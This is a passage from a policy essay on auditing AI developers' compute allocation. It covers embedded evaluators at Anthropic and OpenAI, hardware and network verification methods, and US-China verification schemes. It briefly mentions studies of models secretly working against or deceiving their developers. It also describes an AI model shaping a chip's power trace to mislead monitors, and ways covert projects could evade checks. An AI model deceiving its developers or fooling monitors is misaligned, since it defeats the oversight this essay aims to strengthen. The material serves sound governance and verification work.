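Employees can talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). These exceptions probably matter little when METR studies whether a model might deceive its developer, but two of them would hinder an allocation audit. Auditors need some customer data to confirm that outsiders requested the inference. They also need the architecture to calculate how many chip-hours a given number of tokens should have taken, although they could time the company's serving software instead.

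Anthropic comes closest to covering compute allocation, since it wants embedded evaluators to monitor measurements like the compute split it has published. But the powers it described in October concern risks, incidents and safety practices, and Infobae notes that Anthropic regards information about its compute as commercially sensitive. METR's access might let it check the published shares, but METR has no required share to enforce.

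### OpenAI's narrower pilot

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four assessors can use some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Each assessor has a limited task. A six-person Apollo team will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Transluce has six weeks to review tests of the models' behaviour, and Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers examine what happens inside the models. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot but judged it well short of Altman's pledge, because the assessors have no access to the company's internal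 chat, can speak only to certain staff, and won't check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

None of these tasks covers how a company divides its compute, so they won't test OpenAI's 20% promise. Altman reaffirmed the promise in August 2024, three months after Leike's complaint, as The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported. No outside auditor is known to have checked whether OpenAI kept it.

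OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, technical difficulty or intellectual property concerns, according to Mother Jones. In an allocation audit, a company could cite the same reasons to withhold information about the jobs it had mislabelled. The simplest remedy is to treat withheld jobs like any other unexplained compute and count them toward the capabilities ceiling.

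### Independence and size

SE Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is too small and too close to the company, and because Anthropic could take back any power it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to give up the audit. These ties haven't stopped METR from publicly criticising Anthropic's evidence, but it is uncertain whether METR would publish a finding that might end its access.

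Embedded evaluators can also have financial ties to the companies they assess. Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for the work directly and already had a joint business group with Accenture, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't do other significant business with the companies they assess. The history of financial auditing supports their view. In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen more for consulting and other services than for its audit, and after Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most such services to listed companies they audit.

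A regulator could remove much of this pressure by choosing the auditors and paying them from a levy on all developers. The AI Futures Project suggests using either a government agency or independent auditors certified by the government, much as governments approve the organisations that inspect ships. It notes that an agency with the power to compel audits might need an act of Congress.

An audit team's size is easier to fix than its independence. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* (2026), Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that six people can't audit a frontier developer and would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He is probably right about an allocation audit. Examining 200 jobs every two weeks, at half a day each, would take ten people working full time, not including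 the time needed to count chips and read contracts. A developer that spends billions of dollars a year on compute could easily pay for a hundred auditors, but it would be harder to find a hundred people who can tell a safety experiment from a capabilities experiment and don't already work for a developer.

### Keeping trade secrets

Companies have a legitimate reason to worry about leaks. An evaluator who can recognise disguised research can also understand it, and could take a training method to a rival without copying any files. Reuters reports that the parties discussed having company employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once.

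Having a company observer present would weaken an audit far more than it would protect secrets, because it would make confidential interviews impossible. Separate teams seem more sensible. The six METR staff at Anthropic work under enforceable agreements and keep what they learn from the rest of METR. METR already sorts sensitive information into six levels, and the strictest limits access to a small internal group, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026).

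An allocation audit should also cause fewer disputes over publication than a study of a model's dangers. The auditors have to read secret code, but they can report just a few percentages and a statement of what they couldn't check. The company would have little reason to redact a finding such as "capabilities R&D used 6% of compute" unless it revealed a breach.

Fear among employees may be a greater obstacle. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, auditors will learn less from employees who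 think a conversation could get them fired. A rule would have to protect these conversations explicitly and specify what staff may disclose.

### What the law requires

In the White House accord of September 2026, the executives of six companies pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The pledge is voluntary, and the companies can choose their own auditors. The accord doesn't address how the companies divide their compute.

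No state sets a share of compute that an auditor could enforce, although Illinois's SB 315 and California's auditor laws concern audits of AI. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to commission yearly independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that clause. Those audits would have tested whether a company followed its own safety plan, so they would have covered compute only if the company had chosen to include an allocation in the plan.

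Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks, but the arrangement lacks the legal powers that bank examiners have. US law lets federal examiners inspect all the affairs of a national bank and question its staff under oath. Anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination can go to prison for up to five years. The agency that supervises national banks charges them fees, but it chooses the examiners, and a bank can't end an examination because it dislikes the findings.

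Even these powers don't guarantee that a company will fix the problems found. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as comparable banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Examiners had found many of the bank's weaknesses but hadn't forced it to fix them quickly enough. A law on compute allocation could reduce this risk by attaching a deadline to each finding. If the company hadn't explained a suspicious job within, say, two weeks, the job's chip-hours would count toward the capabilities ceiling without any decision by the regulator.

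## Checks on chips and networks, and agreements between rival states

A deadline for explaining a suspicious job is useful only if the government wants the explanation. Within one country, the government can make suppliers hand over contracts, protect employees who talk, and punish a company that won't cooperate. But a government that wants its own developers to win an international race could instead arrest an engineer who spoke to foreign inspectors, refuse the inspectors visas, tell the electricity supplier to misreport a site's consumption, or build an undeclared data centre on a military base. A 5% ceiling in the US probably needs China to accept something similar, so each country would have to guard against the other's government doing these things.

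Fines would also stop working, because no government would collect $10 billion from a company for research that the government itself had secretly ordered. The other country could impose sanctions or leave the agreement, but leaving would restart the race that both had agreed to avoid.

Baker and colleagues designed their scheme to catch states determined to cheat. Its six layers are security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews, and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle reveal a violation by itself. The layers that rely on people need little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical ones until engineers have done much more work on them.

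### Whistleblowers whose own government is watching

A state can read its citizens' messages and follow people to a foreign embassy, so an ordinary hotline would be dangerous to use. Baker and colleagues propose visits of equal length to premises that the verifying side has secured. If all relevant employees went in person, these visits would hide a whistleblower's identity from the police as well as from managers.

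The interviews would require modest resources. If 5,000 employees each made a one-hour visit twice a year, the interviews would take 10,000 hours a year and need about seven rooms in regular use.

The visits work best for finding mislabelled compute at a declared company, because the verifier has a staff list to check. People at a secret site would not be on any list. For them, Scher suggests anonymous channels, rewards, and guaranteed asylum for whistleblowers and their families, since a state can threaten relatives who stay behind.

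The verifier also has to act on a report without exposing its source. If inspectors ask to see a particular hall the week after its engineers visited, the state will know where to look for the informant. They could include the hall in a later batch of routine inspections, but the violation would continue until then.

### What instruments could add

Machines are harder to intimidate than people. They could also help a domestic regulator, mainly with the 70% floor for external inference.

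| Check | What it measures | What it could show about allocation | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bandwidth limits | Data entering and leaving each rack of chips | Chips declared as inference aren't jointly training a large model | Simple devices, perhaps a year to install securely |
| Network taps and recomputation | Whether recorded outputs match a declared program | Declared inference came from the declared models | Prototypes |
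| Power and other sensors | Electricity use, heat and similar signals | Roughly how much work the chips did, and perhaps what kind | Sensors exist, but their readings are easy to misinterpret |
| Secure hardware | The chip's own signed record of the code it ran | Chip-hours used by each program | Partly built into current chips, but not secure enough |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Whether a particular model produced an output | The same as recomputation, without revealing the model | Research prototype |

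No instrument in the table can tell safety research from capabilities research, so somebody still has to read the experiments.

### Limiting what a rack can send

A rack is a cabinet of servers, and a current one holds the equivalent of about 100 H100 chips. Racks that train a model together constantly exchange updates to it over cables that can carry around 400 gigabytes a second. Racks that serve customers mostly receive and send text. A verifier could remove the fast cables between racks and attach devices that limit traffic on the remaining connections.

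One published proposal sets the limit at about 100 kilobytes a second per rack. It starts from Google, which had roughly 3 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 and processed 480 trillion tokens a month. Spread evenly over 30,000 racks, that is about 6,000 tokens a second for each rack, or some 20 kilobytes of text, so the limit leaves a fivefold margin. For a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, a full update would take:

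1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 100,000 bytes per second = 10 million seconds, or about 116 days

Training normally needs thousands of updates, so ordinary methods would become hopeless.

The limit depends on several generous assumptions. It allows for text but not for video or AI agents that watch a computer screen. It also assumes that Google's tokens were spread over all its chips, although many were doing other work. If a third of the chips had handled all the tokens, each rack would have needed 60 kilobytes a second on average, and busy racks would have exceeded the limit. Another analyst assumed a limit of 10 megabytes a second, at which the same update would take a little over a day.

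Developers may also learn to train with much less communication. A rough extrapolation from a model with 72 billion parameters suggests that a limit of 10 megabytes a second might slow the training of a trillion-parameter model only about tenfold. Nobody has published a test at that scale. Reinforcement learning already needs less communication, because much of it is inference, in which the model generates attempts at a problem.

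At the example company, the limits would apply to the 7,000 racks that it declares as external inference. They would make it much harder to use 50,000 of those chips for one hidden training run, but would do little to stop the same chips from running thousands of small experiments, each inside a single rack. The company could also no longer move chips between customers and research during the day. This would make it somewhat less efficient, but inspectors could then verify the 70% share partly by checking which cables are plugged in.

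### Rerunning a sample of the work

A bandwidth limit shows how much data left a rack but not what the data was. For a verifier to check the content, the company would first register the exact model and software it uses to serve customers. A network tap would then record everything that enters and leaves the racks. The verifier would pick some responses at random, regenerate them on a separate cluster and compare the results with the recording.

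If all 7,000 racks used their full 100 kilobytes a second, the taps would record about 60 terabytes a day, so storage is not an obstacle. The sample can also be small. If 1% of responses came from something other than the registered model, 500 random checks would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

Honest responses don't always match either. Chips may add the same numbers in a different order, and the resulting tiny rounding differences can change a word. Current prototypes can't account for about 1% of output even when nobody is cheating, which leaves room for a company to send out something else. Developers can avoid most of the differences by keeping the order of operations the same. The AI company Thinking Machines reports that this slows its software by about 5%.

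Recomputation also cannot detect work whose results stay inside the rack. The verifier would have to establish that the declared responses kept the chips busy, or periodically erase each rack's memory so that secret results couldn't accumulate. An early test of erasure took about 24 hours for one rack and left the erasure of more than 100 terabytes unconfirmed. Erasing every rack weekly at that speed would use up 14% of a company's inference capacity. Moving permanent storage outside the rack might cut the time to under an hour.

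The cluster that reruns the work needs a copy of the model, so the company will worry about theft. Limiting the cluster's outgoing connection to about 1,000 bits a second would reduce this risk, because stealing a trillion-parameter model at that speed would take about 250 years. But a ten-kilobyte description of a new training method could still be sent out in 80 seconds, and it could be worth almost as much to a rival as the model.

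### Power meters and secure chips

Training and inference put different demands on a chip, so software can often infer which one a chip is running from its power use, temperature and memory traffic. If the chip reports these figures, its owner can falsify them. An external meter is harder to falsify, but the owner can still change what it measures by changing what the chip runs. In one demonstration, an AI model trained a small neural network while making the chip's power use trace the outline of a reclining man. The likeness was imperfect, but it showed that a power curve is weak evidence of what a chip is computing.

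Power meters are more useful for estimating how much work a site did in total. Baker and colleagues would compare this estimate with the work the company has declared and partly rerun. This is the same method as the compute account, except that it uses a physical measurement instead of the company's own logs.

Secure hardware would be the most direct check. Many chips can already confirm that they started with approved software, and some can produce a signed statement of the code they are running. If every chip in the example company reliably produced these statements, auditors could add up the chip-hours for each program. Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually give the smallest margin of error of any layer.

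But researchers have repeatedly broken secure chips of this kind, and a company has physical access to its own chips for years. China might also suspect Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading chips, of helping an American developer forge the signatures. Some researchers propose putting each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, built to a public design that both countries could inspect. That idea has made little visible progress.

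### Proofs that keep the model secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing why. A company could use one to prove that a registered model produced a particular response without showing anyone the model, so it would not have to fear theft.

The obstacle has been the amount of computation that proofs require. In an independent experiment with very small models, proving an output took over a million times as long as producing it. In November 2026 Anthropic released a much faster prototype, FlashProve, tested on a model with 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) put the overhead at about 72 times ordinary inference, rising to 94 times under the heaviest load.

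Proving every response would still be prohibitively expensive for a company, but proving a random sample would take little compute. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100, so a single chip could produce proofs for 10,000 requests of 1,024 tokens in about 26 hours. A regulator's computer could check them in two days, at 17 seconds each. If even 0.1% of the company's responses had come from an unregistered model, a sample of that size would almost certainly include some of them.

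FlashProve isn't ready for this use. It works on a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, whereas commercial services normally use decimals. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from the ordinary version fully matched those from the whole-number version. A company would have to change how it runs the model for customers, or the regulator would have to accept looser matches that prove less. Anthropic describes the code as an unmaintained research project and hasn't announced plans to use it in its own products.

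Anthropic suggested that such proofs could help verify compliance with pacing requirements, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026). They would cover only part of an allocation rule, because a proof ties a response to a model but doesn't show who wanted the response or what the company's other chips were doing at the time.

### How many chips a state could hide

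All of these instruments are in declared data centres, so an agreement between states also needs a way to find undeclared ones. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes Plan A, a deal that the US and China make in 2029 to delay superintelligence and open up their AI research. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Under Plan A, chip factories would sell only to licensed customers and admit inspectors from both countries. This would be easier because one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations. *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in very large data centres, and the chipmakers' customer records would lead inspectors to many of the others. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, say that monitoring equipment might add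 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

Critics called the scheme Orwellian. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the US already requires manufacturers and pharmacies that handle medicines such as Xanax to register and submit to inspection. The comparison is fair for registration, but Plan A would eventually let either country halt the chips remotely, which nobody can do to a pharmacy. Baker and colleagues advise requiring several parties to approve any such use of a monitoring system.

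About 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025, so the missing 1.5% would be 240,000, nearly five times the example company's capabilities allowance. But those chips would have many owners, and a state would have to gather them in secret. One of the plan's authors gives a median estimate of about 0.5% for the share of the world's compute that a competent Chinese project could divert, or 80,000 H100-equivalents at the 2025 total. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029, and 0.5% of that would be a million.

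These figures are largely judgement. *Additional research for Plan A* calls its modelling of covert projects a best guess, and says team members had different intuitions about it. Even China's total is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrives at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents by two separate methods, but claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude. An outsider who doesn't know whether the total is one million or five million can't notice that 80,000 chips are missing. Inspectors would have to build the list from sales records and site visits, and intelligence agencies would have to look for sites that aren't on it. The Institute for Progress recommends that US agencies develop their own ways to monitor compute, which would not depend on anyone's cooperation.

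In July 2026, an outside assessment of Plan A's technical checks used the group's most optimistic figure, that only 0.1% of compute would escape monitoring. At that level, the checks should aim to slow secret training on the monitored chips about 1,000-fold. Slowing it further would gain little, because the hidden chips would already be doing most of the forbidden work. The assessment couldn't establish that any check reaches this target. Its questions included how far low-communication training will improve and how a verifier could reliably tell from a program's code whether it trains a model. One of the people behind the plan agreed that several of these questions are still open.

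Such a deal may be more likely to fail in some way other than cheating. Plan A puts the chance that it breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years at about 50%, and the chance that a covert project overtakes it, or threatens to, at around 20%.

### Research too small to find

Scher's paper examines how states could verify a complete ban on AI research, which would be harder than verifying a limit on its share of compute. Eight H100s would be enough to develop about half of the innovations that Barnett studied. At 40% utilisation, they could do the roughly 10²¹ FLOP required in under four days. They would draw about 12 kilowatts, little more than a home charger for an electric car, and renting them for that long would cost around $2,000. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

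Scher therefore relies mostly on people. His 28 possible mechanisms include search warrants, sting operations, full-time inspectors at AI companies, and AI systems that scan research code and report only apparent violations. Plausibly only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do frontier research, so a verifier could hope to keep track of them. Scher also guesses that making the work a crime would cut effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its former level, because most companies and investors would obey, though he calls this estimate speculative.

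Once AI systems can replace human researchers, a ban would also depend on keeping those systems out of reach, because they are much easier to copy and conceal than scientists.

Under an allocation rule, verifiers would only have to find thousands of chips, which takes far less intrusive inspection.

### Inspectors and spies

The US and the Soviet Union had much the same argument over nuclear tests. From 1958 they and Britain negotiated over a ban. Instruments abroad could detect explosions in the atmosphere, but a small underground test was hard to distinguish from an earthquake. The Americans at first wanted to send inspectors to the sites of around 20 suspicious tremors a year, and by early 1963 they had reduced that to seven. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who regarded the inspections as a pretext for espionage, offered two or three.

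Suppose a country has 100 suspicious tremors in a year and ten are secret tests. If inspectors choose at random and always recognise a test, three visits give them a 27% chance of finding at least one, seven give them a 53% chance, and 20 give them a 90% chance. But each extra visit would also have given foreigners another look at Soviet territory, and the two sides never agreed on a number of visits. The treaty they signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could monitor from outside the other's territory, and left underground testing legal.

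An AI agreement might similarly limit large data centres but not small research. Inspections would reveal more than under the earlier agreement, because the code that shows whether a job is legal may also be the secret a rival wants. Plan A deals with this by making the research public, which gives inspectors much more freedom but also gives any covert project the same methods. One of its authors estimates that covert projects could use about 38% of all progress under full openness and 7% under strict secrecy.

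Inspectors can instead use instruments that check one narrow fact. Khrushchev was willing to allow three unmanned seismic stations on Soviet soil. Under the later Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors used neutron readings to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one with an identical first stage. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) argues that AI offers no comparable signal, since nothing measurable from outside shows how a model will behave. This is a good objection to treaties about behaviour, but it applies less to limits on compute, because chips, electricity and network traffic are physical.

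Legal rights to inspect can also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the other member cannot refuse, but Scher notes that no member has ever demanded one. Arms-control treaties from the 1970s onwards more often protected each side's own satellites and sensors from interference.

Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* cites as a model Project Vela, the American programme that spent years of public money on better instruments for detecting nuclear tests. Amodo works on verification, so it has an interest in such funding. But it also wants an independent team to attack the new verification devices and publish the results, including failures, which is the right condition to attach to the money.

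### Whether one country needs the instruments

Within the US, interviews and embedded auditors could probably enforce compute shares without these instruments, as the AI Futures Project believes. American auditors could have the backing of a court, and they could ask about an experiment's purpose, which sensors can't detect. They could also start work without waiting for a tamper-proof case to be designed.

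Instruments would still help with external inference, where the example company has 700,000 chips and could hide the misuse of 50,000, and auditors can read only a tiny sample of the jobs. Limiting bandwidth and recording traffic would make those chips less useful for secret training. A domestic regulator could use simpler instruments than a treaty would need, because it wouldn't have to convince China that they worked as claimed.

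Auditors in San Francisco can't see into Chinese data centres, which limits how long a strict American rule could last. Amodei wrote that if democracies slow down by more than their companies' lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer from anyone.
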